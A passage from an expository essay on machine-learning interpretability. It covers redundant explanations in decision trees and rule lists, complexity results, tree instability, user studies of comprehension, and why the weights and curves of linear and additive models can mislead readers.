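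A different simplification makes the counts of redundant paths conservative. A sufficient reason has to hold even for combinations of features that could never occur, such as a borrower with a mortgage and no debts. Ruling these out would leave every redundant path redundant and make some others redundant too.

### Rule lists and rule sets

The same group then extended the argument to decision lists and decision sets, which also have a reputation for being readable. A decision list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule whose condition holds makes the prediction. A decision set has similar rules in no particular order. *No silver bullet* (2023) calls such a model "comprehensible" if a person can find a minimal reason by hand, just by inspecting the model.

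The natural explanation for a prediction by a decision list is the rule that made it, but this can be worse than a tree's path. One of the paper's examples is a list of seven rules that begins like this, with letters for the conditions:

1. If A and C, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if C but not A, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if D and F, predict 0.

When B, D and F are true and the rest are false, the second rule makes the prediction. But B, D and F are not a sufficient reason for it, because if A and C were also true, the first rule would have applied instead. Adding "not C" makes the reason sufficient. B is then unnecessary, since without it the case would fall through to the fourth rule and get the same prediction. The minimal reason is therefore D, F and not C, whereas the second rule omits "not C" and includes B. A path through a decision tree may also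 include unnecessary conditions, but it is always a sufficient reason.

Computing a minimal reason is also harder for lists than for trees, although existing solvers do it quickly in practice. *No silver bullet* proves that even deciding whether some change to the input would alter a list's prediction is NP-complete. Researchers know no polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems and generally expect that none exists.

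A more basic problem with rule sets is that they may not define a single prediction to explain. Two rules that make different predictions may both apply to the same case, or no rule may apply. The paper's experiments cover trees and lists but not sets, so its conclusion about sets rests only on argument.

### How trees compare with linear models and neural networks

If trees need an algorithm to explain them, are they any better than a neural network? In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare models by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions. For a given question, they treat one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first belongs to an easier class of problems. Their analysis uses only yes-or-no features, and their linear models predict yes when the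 score reaches a threshold.

They studied only the smallest reasons, leaving out minimal ones for lack of space. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives the missing results for trees and networks. For linear models, the answer follows from the result for smallest reasons, since any smallest reason is also minimal.

| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
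| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimal reason | polynomial | polynomial | one coNP-complete check per feature |
| Find a smallest reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest changes that reverse the prediction | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count the inputs that get a "yes" once some features are fixed | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

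coNP-complete problems are NP-complete problems with the yes and no answers swapped, and are thought to be just as intractable. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and #P-complete problems are hard counting problems.

For a linear model, a smallest reason is easy to find. One ranks the features by how strongly each supports the prediction, holds the strongest at its actual value, sets all the others as unfavourably as possible, and checks whether the score still reaches the threshold. If it doesn't, one also holds the next strongest, and so on until it does. In the lender's points system, the applicant's savings are the strongest feature and are enough on their own.

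Features in a tree have no such ranking. For each leaf with a different prediction, a reason must include at least one feature that blocks it, making it unreachable, and only certain features can do so. On the five-question winning path in the tic-tac-toe tree, for example, either the top left or the top right corner blocks the first "no win" leaf from the top of the diagram, only the top right blocks the second, and only the bottom right blocks the third. It is easy to find a set of features that blocks every such leaf and from which none can be removed, but finding the smallest such set can require an enormous search.

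That difficulty seldom matters for small trees, because a path with six features has only 64 subsets and a computer can check them all quickly. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports smallest reasons for trees that recognise handwritten digits from their pixels, so the task can be feasible for larger trees too. But there is no general shortcut, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) examines how hard it is to find a reason even close to the smallest size.

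For a neural network, even checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is intractable in the worst case, while for a tree it takes one pass through the tree. Trees do better than networks on every row of the table. Linear models are better than trees for finding the smallest reasons but worse for counting, so neither is better overall. The advantage of trees in counting is smaller than it looks, because good approximations are easy to compute for linear models.

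Barceló and colleagues do not offer this as the definitive meaning of interpretability. Their results describe the worst case and depend on the choice of questions. They are also little guide to whether people can understand a model. A linear model with 10,000 features gets "polynomial" in four rows out of five, but nobody could understand it as a whole. The comparison does show that the redundancy of paths is no reason to prefer a neural network, whose predictions are far harder to explain to the same standard.

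### Whether redundancy matters

A redundant explanation is still correct, since everyone who gives the same answers as the applicant will get the same decision. Marques-Silva concedes this, but he thinks redundancy is a problem because it draws attention to features that don't matter and because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. He adds that if redundancy were acceptable, one might as well report every feature as the explanation.

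That last argument is weak because redundancy comes in degrees. One of the datasets from 2020 has 118 features, and the commercial program's tree for it applies at most six tests to any case. A list of six items, one of them redundant, is much closer to a good explanation than a list of 118.

A better argument is that an unnecessary test can mislead. Izza and colleagues discuss a small tree, again from OSDT, that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two earlier offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. All three facts are on her path, so a judge might suppose that her clean juvenile record counted against her. But the tree would make the same prediction if she had committed juvenile crimes, because her age and earlier offences are sufficient. The path accurately records the tests applied, but it is easy to misread as a list of reasons for the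 prediction.

Someone who wants to know why the tree tested for juvenile crimes, or which branch to prune, needs the path, because a minimal reason would leave out the relevant step. But the defendant and the judge are more likely to want to know what the prediction depended on.

The second reply is that a tree can be transparent even if shortening its explanations takes an algorithm. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable "as long as" interpretability means succinct explanations. Someone who takes interpretability to mean simulatability can accept every theorem and still call a small tree transparent, because people can follow it by hand despite its redundant tests. *No silver bullet* asserts that most people could not find the two-corner reason in the tic-tac-toe tree by inspection. That is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples and computations,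 and finding out how people understand trees requires experiments with people.

Shortening the paths takes almost no time. In the 2020 experiments, the commercial program took 70 seconds on average to train a tree, and removing the redundancy from all its paths took 0.06 seconds. A separate method produces the shortened explanation, but Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply to it, because a minimal reason is guaranteed to hold for the tree itself. Izza and colleagues come close to this view, suggesting that trees can justifiably be called interpretable because rigorous explanations are so easy to compute, even though the paths themselves are neither short nor free of redundancy.

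A drawback of minimal reasons is that an input may have many of them, whereas it has only one path through a tree. In a tree for the coil2000 dataset, one path of ten tests contains 39 minimal reasons, each with two to four features. All 39 are correct, so whoever issues the explanation can choose which one the person sees, and could pick the least embarrassing one.

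## Size, instability and what readers make of decision trees

Shortening a path explains one prediction better, but it does not help someone understand how the tree makes predictions about people in general. The tree may be too large to understand, a handful of records may have determined its first test, or its tests may mean nothing to the reader. How much these problems matter depends partly on the readers, and a few experiments have measured how well people use trees.

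### How large a tree can get

A tree of depth d can have up to 2ᵈ leaves, and some simple rules need all of them. Suppose each case consists of ten yes-or-no inputs, and the task is to decide whether an odd number of them are "yes". A person could do this by counting. But changing any one input changes the answer, so every path through the tree must test all ten, and the tree has 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves.

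No path in this tree is redundant, and tracing one case takes only ten questions. But the whole tree would fill many pages, and a reader who did not already know the rule would struggle to find it.

The number of inputs doesn't explain why this tree is so big. A tree that approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions also has ten inputs, but it needs only eleven leaves. Räz holds that models in general become less interpretable as the number of inputs grows, which is reasonable as a rule of thumb.

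Much of the larger tree is repetition. The answers "yes, no" and "no, yes" to the first two questions leave the same problem to solve, but the tree repeats the remaining questions for each. Mues, Baesens and colleagues regard this copying as one of the main drawbacks of trees, because it can make them too large for the experts who have to validate them. As an alternative, they consider decision diagrams, in which branches can rejoin. A diagram for the ten inputs only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs one question about the first input and two about each of the others, for a total of 19 questions instead of 1,023.

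### Neural networks rewritten as trees

If a model were transparent just because it is a tree, many neural networks would be transparent too. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to convert a network into a tree that gives exactly the same outputs. The method is simplest for networks built from rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with two inputs and two such units:

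f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Each unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the maximum signs disappear and only a linear formula is left. So a tree can check the units one at a time and put the right formula at each leaf:

```
x₁ + x₂ > 1?
├── yes → x₁ > x₂?
│         ├── yes → 3x₂ − x₁ − 1
│         └── no  → x₁ + x₂ − 1
└── no  → x₁ > x₂?
          ├── yes → 2x₂ − 2x₁
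          └── no  → 0
```

A network with more layers works the same way, except that the question about a later unit differs from branch to branch, because the unit's input depends on which earlier units are on.

Every unit adds a level to the tree, so d units give up to 2ᵈ leaves. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer alone would produce 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. Networks with smoothly curved units would need infinitely many branches, unless one approximates the curves with straight pieces.

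Some of these branches can be removed because no input can reach them. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. The network's tree had 16 leaves, but the questions on some paths contradicted each other, and removing those paths left five leaves. The smaller tree's five regions were not symmetrical around zero, which showed that the network had not learned that x² is the same for x and −x. The formula for all inputs above 1 was 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 14.5 at x = 5, where the right answer is 25.

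That tree is readable because the network has only one input and four hidden units. Even with two inputs, the tests become hard to interpret. For a network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, the tree first checks the sign of −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95. It also stores 39 numbers, while the network stores 15.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, present a faster exact conversion that covers more types of network. They warn that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, because each test combines several features. Conversion may also still be impractical for complex networks, such as those that process images. They use the tree mainly to calculate how important each feature is to the network's output, so a person would read a list of importances rather than the tree.

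The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that a network with M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves in which tests combine several features. The same function can therefore be written as a small network or a very large tree.

Defenders of trees could fairly reply that they mean ordinary trees, which test one feature at a time and have a fixed prediction at each leaf. They would then be conceding that tree form helps only when the tests meet some standard. Even the tree with 1,024 leaves, which meets that standard, is unreadable as a whole.

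### Different trees from almost the same data

Even a very small tree can mislead a reader about how firmly the data support it. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 old loans and knows two things about each borrower:

| Steady income | Savings | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 360 | 40 |
| yes | no | 51 | 49 |
| no | yes | 50 | 50 |
| no | no | 40 | 360 |

A tree whose only question is about income approves the first two rows and declines the others. It would approve 89 defaulters and decline 90 good borrowers, for a total of 179 errors. A tree whose only question is about savings makes 181 errors, so the standard algorithm starts with income. Adding a second question about savings would not remove any errors, so the finished tree has only one question.

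Now suppose three of the 51 borrowers in the second row who repaid did have savings after all, so they move to the first row. The income tree still makes 179 errors, but the savings tree now makes 178, so the algorithm chooses savings. Correcting three of the 1,000 records has changed the whole tree, while the chosen tree's accuracy on these loans has gone from 82.1% to 82.2%.

The two trees give different results for everyone who has one asset but not the other, about a fifth of the borrowers. If an applicant has a steady income but no savings, the first tree would approve her because of her income, and the second would decline her for lack of savings. Each explanation is correct about its own tree. Minimal sufficient reasons do not resolve the conflict, since each is minimal only for the tree it comes from.

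In a larger tree the effect can spread, because a different first question changes which cases reach every question below it.

A missing feature is easy to misread for the same reason. A reader of the first tree might conclude that savings are unrelated to repayment, but they predict it almost as well as income does. The tree omits savings because most borrowers have both a high income and savings or neither, so savings add little once the tree has split on income.

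Whether instability matters depends on what the tree is used for. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what the tree in force that day did, and she can read that from the tree. A researcher who wants to know what makes people repay should not put much weight on a first question chosen over another by a margin of two errors. The lender can check for instability by retraining on slightly different samples of its records and comparing the resulting trees. Averaging many such trees, as a random forest does, makes the predictions steadier but leaves no single tree to read.

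### What a test means to the reader

A test in a decision tree can be easy to carry out but hard to interpret. The digit-recognising tree from the first section checked the brightness of single pixels, and features that analysts construct can be just as obscure. Suppose a lender's tree checks whether "component 3" is above 0.41, where component 3 is a weighted sum of forty categories of spending. An applicant can compare the two numbers but still not understand why she was refused.

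An extreme case is a tree with the single question "Is the risk score above 640?", where a neural network calculates the score. Anyone can simulate this tree, but it is exactly as opaque as the network, because understanding its decisions requires understanding how the network calculates the score. Judging whether a tree is transparent therefore requires knowing where its features come from.

When the features are meaningful, readers may make a different mistake and take a split for a cause. A tree might approve loan applicants who have had the same phone number for five years, because people with settled lives repay more often. Keeping her number would not make an applicant more likely to repay. Similarly, a tree trained on the pneumonia records could have contained a legible split that sent patients with asthma to a low-risk leaf.

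Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using the model to understand the world. Readers can understand a short tree without it helping them understand the world, because the algorithm chooses splits by how much they reduce error, and a variable can reduce error just by being associated with the outcome.

### Experiments with readers

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with two other formats usually considered readable. Business students who had never used any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case.

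Asking people for their opinions can give a different result. Allahyari and Lavesson, also in 2011, showed 50 students pairs of models and asked which was easier to understand, and the students preferred trees to sets of rules. But that is a judgement about how a model looks, and is little evidence of whether the students could have used it correctly.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, measured both. Their 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and informatics students, and 52 of them completed all 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects. The share of correct answers depended heavily on the task:

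| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Say which features would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which are irrelevant for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 72.8% |

Nearly everyone could follow a path, but many had trouble using the tree to learn something about the animals. On the third task, data-mining experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%. On the last task, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

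The third task is especially relevant to the dispute over redundant paths, because people must separate the features that matter from those that don't. *No silver bullet* asserted that most people could not find a minimal reason in a small tree by looking at it. The experiment suggests that people with some training can do a good deal of this reasoning by eye when the tree is small, but it does not settle the question, because respondents were working out how to reach a different class, not what guaranteed the current one.

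Piltaver and colleagues also varied the trees to see what made them hard to use. The best predictor of slow answers was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to look at to answer. In the classification task, greater question depth slowed people significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question seem harder in 16. Errors became more common with depth in the other three tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence that depth slows people is much stronger than the evidence that it leads to mistakes.

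The number of leaves slowed people less, and mainly on non-trivial questions. It mattered more when they had to scan the whole tree, and it was the main factor in how they judged trees overall, with a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating across 11 trees, compared with 0.57 for depth. A short path therefore most helps someone tracing her own case, while someone auditing the model benefits most from a tree with few leaves.

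Readers also took longer to check statements containing a negation and made more mistakes on them. This effect was larger than that of depth or the number of leaves. Paths through trees contain many negations, such as "no steady income" and "no guarantor".

The way the researchers drew the tree also affected how comprehensible respondents found it. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means one version is much more comprehensible than the other, respondents gave a graphical tree an average of 2.31 over the same tree in plain text. A tree with 4 leaves scored 1.92 over one with 10, and meaningful names for features and classes scored 1.54 over meaningless ones. Each comparison rests on a single question, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, they support Muehlhauser's suspicion that some of what people call a model's transparency comes from its user interface.

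These respondents all worked in or studied computing. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online who had at least a high school education, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on artificial data with two to five features named only by letters. Participants first calculated the model's output for one input, then judged what it would be after a small change to that input. The researchers chose the cases so that guessing would be right half the time on each task.

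| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did clearly better with trees, and on the second task they did no better than chance with neural networks. Part of the gap may arise because they saw the tree as a diagram but had to work through the other two models as a worksheet of multiplications and additions. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the worksheet tasks. The comparison therefore shows that following a tree is easier for people than doing arithmetic with a linear model, but it does not test whether they could have learned more from reading the linear model's weights.

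Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed for each prediction. In one of their trees, a path of five questions took 17 operations and a path of ten took 32, so for trees the count mostly measures path length. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, though the link with mistakes was clear only for trees, perhaps because the other models covered a narrower range of counts. Piltaver and colleagues had shown that depth affected speed but could not reliably show that it affected errors, and this result partly fills that gap.

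Nearly a quarter of these participants misread the tree on the first task, whereas the computing specialists and students almost never misclassified an animal. Training, the familiar animals and the named features probably each explain part of the difference. Slack and colleagues also put no limit on the depth of their trees. Whatever the causes, a tree that its developers find easy to follow may still confuse many of the people it is used on.

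Designers can take the reader into account when they build a tree. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, a 2023 workshop paper, describes a method that models how well users will comprehend a tree. In a test with data on Crohn's disease, the method significantly improved users' understanding and how well they classified cases.

### Keeping trees small

One defence of decision trees is that they can be kept small. Holte (1993) collected early evidence that small trees often suffice. In one study of pruning, the method that produced the most accurate trees left only two or three leaves in four of the five domains. In another study, rules involving at most two features beat more complex rules on four of five datasets. Results from a few early datasets cannot show that small trees are enough elsewhere.

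The simplest way to keep a tree small is to limit its depth. A limit of three allows at most 8 leaves, and a limit of six at most 64. But the standard algorithm uses limited depth poorly because it is greedy, meaning it chooses the question that looks best at each point without accounting for later ones. Suppose a lender approves applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either condition first leaves two groups that are each half approved and half declined. A greedy algorithm therefore scores that question no higher than an irrelevant one, although a tree of depth two could classify every applicant correctly.

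GOSDT, a successor to the OSDT algorithm from Rudin's group, instead searches for the best tree as a whole. For yes-or-no predictions, it can minimise

(share of training cases predicted wrongly) + λ × (number of leaves)

where the developer chooses λ, the price of a leaf. With 1,000 loans and λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than ten predictions to be worth adding.

There are far too many possible trees to try them all, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without building them. Splitting a leaf can remove no more errors than the leaf makes. If it makes ten or fewer, removing them all would not outweigh the penalty for adding questions, so the search can stop there. A leaf with twenty cases or fewer never needs splitting, because predicting the more common outcome gets at most ten wrong. Some errors are also unavoidable. If two borrowers have identical features and only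 one repaid, every tree gets one of them wrong, which reduces the number of errors that splitting could remove.

GOSDT also stores its results for each group of cases and reuses them when another sequence of questions leads to the same group. For example, "steady income, then no savings" leaves the same loans as "no savings, then steady income", and the best questions to ask next depend only on which loans are left. When the search finishes, it has proved that no other tree built from the available questions has a better score on the training data.

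With this proof, a developer can tell whether a small tree is inaccurate because small trees cannot do better or because the algorithm missed a good one. The search can still take very long in the worst case, particularly when numerical features have many possible cut-offs.

Finding an optimal tree does not solve the other problems. Six of the eight paths in OSDT's tic-tac-toe tree were redundant. In the lender's table, the income tree has the best possible score before the clerk's correction and the savings tree has it afterwards, so an optimal algorithm would switch trees just as the greedy one did. Penalizing leaves also cannot make a complicated rule simple. For the rule about an odd number of ten inputs, with all combinations equally common and λ = 0.01, the best-scoring tree is a single leaf, which is easy to read but useless because it is wrong half the time. This example does not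 establish how often real problems force a choice between readability and accuracy.

### When a tree is simulatable

A person can simulate a single prediction if the path is short, each test compares one feature with a value she can look up, and the diagram makes the next step obvious. What counts as short depends on the reader. The computing specialists and students in Piltaver's experiment made very few errors on paths of up to seven questions, but the online participants in Slack's experiment did markedly worse as paths grew longer.

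To understand how the tree treats everyone, a person also has to read and compare all its leaves. Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with up to 11 leaves and caution against applying their results to much larger ones. Billa and colleagues, among others, have kept trees readable by limiting them to six questions, but that limit allows nearly six times as many leaves. An applicant can probably follow her own case within that limit, but an auditor may not be able to understand the whole tree.

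## Whether linear and additive models can be read from their weights and curves

Linear and additive models have no paths, so a reader looks at their weights or curves instead. Suppose a lender's linear model starts every applicant at 2 points, adds 0.5 for each $10,000 of income and subtracts 0.8 for each late payment. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has paid late three times scores

2 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6

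Her income added 2 points and her late payments cost her 2.4.

A feature with a large weight is not necessarily important. Billa and colleagues write that a weight's magnitude and sign "directly indicate contribution", but the magnitude depends on the feature's units. If the lender recorded income in single dollars, the weight on income would fall to 0.00005 and every score would stay the same. Even when features share a common scale, a large weight may make little difference. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier essay for the website KDnuggets, Lipton mentions a heavily weighted feature that has the same value 95% of the time. A large penalty for past bankruptcy, for example, does not distinguish between applicants who have never been bankrupt.

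A reader can avoid both mistakes by comparing what the features contribute to actual scores. Correlated features cause more trouble.

### When features overlap

Suppose the lender records each applicant's income twice, from a payslip and from a tax return, and the two figures agree for everyone in the training data. For an applicant with income x, a model with weights (1, 0) on the two figures gives a score of x, and a model with weights (3, −2) gives 3x − 2x, which is also x. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same score, so testing on such data cannot show that one pair is better than another.

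Someone reading the second model might conclude that a high income on the tax return counts against an applicant, and in a sense it does. For an applicant whose payslip showed 40 and whose tax return showed 50, the first model would give 40 and the second 3 × 40 − 2 × 50 = 20. The weights correctly describe how each model would treat her, but the lender had no evidence for either treatment because its records contained nobody like her.

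Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which rules out (3, −2). If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the best choice is (0.5, 0.5). If it is the sum of their absolute values, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good. The credit each figure gets therefore depends on the penalty and the training algorithm, because all these weights fit the data equally well.

Features are seldom identical, but partial overlap can be enough to reverse a sign. One might expect a diabetes model to give sugar intake a positive weight. Lipton points out that if the model also has blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better, training will shift weight to that, and features that ought to count in favour of a diagnosis may end up counting against it. His other example is flu vaccination, whose weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes features such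 as old age. Some invented figures illustrate this:

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

If vaccination is the only feature, it gets a positive weight, because most vaccinated people are old. Once the model includes age, the weight becomes negative.

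### Weights on features that carry no signal

A feature can even get a large weight when it has no relation to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal s mixed with a distraction d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat:

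x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. If the signal is 2 and the heartbeat is 5, the channels read 7 and 5, and subtracting recovers the 2. Both weights have the same size, although the second channel contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call a feature like the second channel a suppressor variable.

If the second channel picked up only a tenth of the heartbeat, the best weights would be (1, −10), so the channel that looks useless would get a weight ten times as large in size as the other. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general formula from which this follows, and concludes that such examples refute the widely accepted idea that linear models are easy to interpret.

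A suppressor can also have a positive weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two mental states differ on average only in the first channel, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. The correlation with the mental state is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for their weighted sum. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

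Suppressors also occur outside brain research. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need age to determine whether a reading is unusual. A patient who saw the weight on age could easily mistake age for a risk factor.

Haufe and colleagues propose a repair, which is to calculate how each feature varies together with the model's output. In the heartbeat example the output is s. It varies with x₁ but not with x₂, provided the signal and the heartbeat are independent, so the result is proportional to (1, 0). In general the calculation is

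a = Σw

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the table of covariances between the features. Someone who has only the weights cannot do this, because Σ comes from the data. The weights can stand in for the result only when the features are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues think hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) investigated how often weights mislead. They took recordings from electrodes in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels, and trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect it. Channels without the signal seldom ranked among the top ten by weight, and these false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. They conclude that researchers can sometimes trust the weights, but acknowledge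 that it is hard to tell when.

A weight of −1 on the heartbeat correctly describes the linear model, which does subtract the heartbeat, so the model is not a black box. The weight misleads only someone who wants to know where the brain signal comes from. Using a black box with post-hoc explanations instead would not solve this problem, since *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that suppressors also mislead common explanation methods.

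### Thousands of engineered features

Lipton's argument about size applies even when no weight is misleading. A program could summarize a linear model's prediction in a sentence naming the features that contributed most, though this could leave out most of the score. Suppose ten features contribute 0.5 points each and another 9,990 contribute 0.01 each. The ten largest account for 5 points out of about 105, so the sentence would omit more than 95% of the score. Lipton observes that evidence in genomics is often spread out like this.

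Linear models also tend to need more data preparation than neural networks, which can often work on lightly processed inputs. To classify documents, a developer might count the words in each, scale every count by how rare the word is, and compress the results into a few hundred weighted sums. The model's weight on one of those sums has no plain meaning and may change with any of these preparation choices. Lipton therefore asks whether developers have to choose between a simple model with features that can't be interpreted and a model that can't be interpreted but uses simple features.

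He grants that networks may be harder to understand than linear models when there are few features. A linear model of any size also has the advantage that its weights apply equally to every case, whereas an effect measured on one case in a network may not hold for others. But those weights are for engineered features. A writer can't read from them what would happen if she changed one word, because that change could alter hundreds of features at once.

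### How additive models work

Backfitting, the classic method of training an additive model, starts with rough curves and improves them one at a time. It fits the first curve to whatever the others leave unexplained, holding those fixed, then does the same for each remaining curve. It repeats this cycle until the curves hardly change.

The Explainable Boosting Machine, a newer kind of additive model, builds its curves from decision trees, as Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*. Each small tree may split on only one feature, for example by whether the applicant has been at her address for more than two years. Training fits the tree to the errors that remain, adds its output to that feature's curve, and goes on to the next feature. After many rounds the model may contain thousands of trees, but the reader never has to look at them, because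 all the trees for one feature add up to a single step-shaped curve.

To follow a prediction, the reader looks up one value on each curve and adds them. Suppose the baseline is 1.2 and an applicant gets +0.4 for her income, −0.3 for two years at her address and −0.9 for three late payments. The total is 0.4, which the logistic formula converts into a probability of repayment:

1 / (1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.60

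A common measure of a feature's importance is the average distance between its curve and the curve's mean over the training cases. This avoids the problem with rare features, because a feature whose curve departs from its mean in only a few cases gets a low score.

Additive models have mostly done well in experiments with users. *NODE-GAM* (2021) summarises three of these experiments. In one, doctors could interpret an additive model. In another, users discovered more patterns with additive models than with decision trees. In the third, users answered questions more accurately with additive models than with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features.

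Finding a sufficient reason for an additive model's prediction can still be hard for a computer, because it has to set the remaining features to their least favourable values, which requires finding the highest and lowest points of their curves. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that this takes polynomial time when the curves are splines (smooth curves pieced together from simple polynomials). When the curves are neural networks or sums of trees, the problem is intractable in the worst case, unless each feature has only a small, fixed set of possible values. This matters less to someone with a complete plot of each curve, who can see the high and low points.

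### Different curves with equal accuracy

Additive models share the problem of overlapping features. If some curve h(x₁) nearly equals another curve k(x₂) throughout the data, then for any number t

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + t·h(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − t·k(x₂)]

so training can move part of the effect from one plot to the other without changing the predictions much. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrate this with simulated data. The outcome depends directly on three features, one of which is almost exactly the square of a fourth. Additive models trained on the right three features had an average test error of 0.528. When the fourth feature replaced its near-square, the error was 0.539, with a spread of about 0.01 between runs. The accuracy gives little reason to prefer one set of plots, but each credits a different feature.

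Chang and colleagues found the same with real data. They trained several kinds of additive model to predict who would reoffend, using the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, collected for research on COMPAS. Three of the models ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender between 74.2% and 74.5% of the time. Yet race had almost no effect in one of them and a strong effect in another. The effect of length of stay also differed, from none in one model to a sharp increase in predicted risk in another.

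The curves for race differed partly because the models choose features differently during training. The standard Explainable Boosting Machine takes the features in turn, fitting each to the remaining errors. The version that showed almost no effect of race always picks the feature that reduces the error most, so correlated features can account for what race would have explained. A flat curve for race is therefore weak evidence that a model treats races alike.

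Chang and colleagues argue that models that concentrate on few features can also predict worse for small groups. On census income data, the version that picks the best feature at each step had 5% more error than the standard version overall, but 19% more for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On the Florida data, its error was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them.

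The type of curve also affects what a reader can notice. In records from intensive care, a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen was often missing for the healthier ones, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Models built from trees showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which could alert a reader to the problem, whereas splines smoothed the drop away. The trees also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

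But when Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that varied smoothly with blood pressure, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A sudden change in a curve is a good reason to check the records, but the training method may have produced it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several models from the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. This gives the experts many more plots to read, but if the curve for race is flat in some models and steep in others, they at least learn that both kinds of curve fit the data about equally well.

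### Pair terms

To represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, developers can add the pair terms mentioned earlier:

f(x) = a + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

With 17 features there are 136 possible pairs, so training usually adds only those that reduce the remaining error most. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes that a reader can inspect each pair as a heat map. But the curve for a single feature no longer shows its whole effect. Zhang and colleagues give the function

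f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

in which the separate curve for x₁ slopes downwards. Yet whenever x₁ is smaller than x₂, increasing it by a small amount raises the output by 0.9 times that amount. Developers can require each pair term to average out to zero along both features, which moves the average effect into the curves, but the reader still needs the heat map to know what happens in a particular case.

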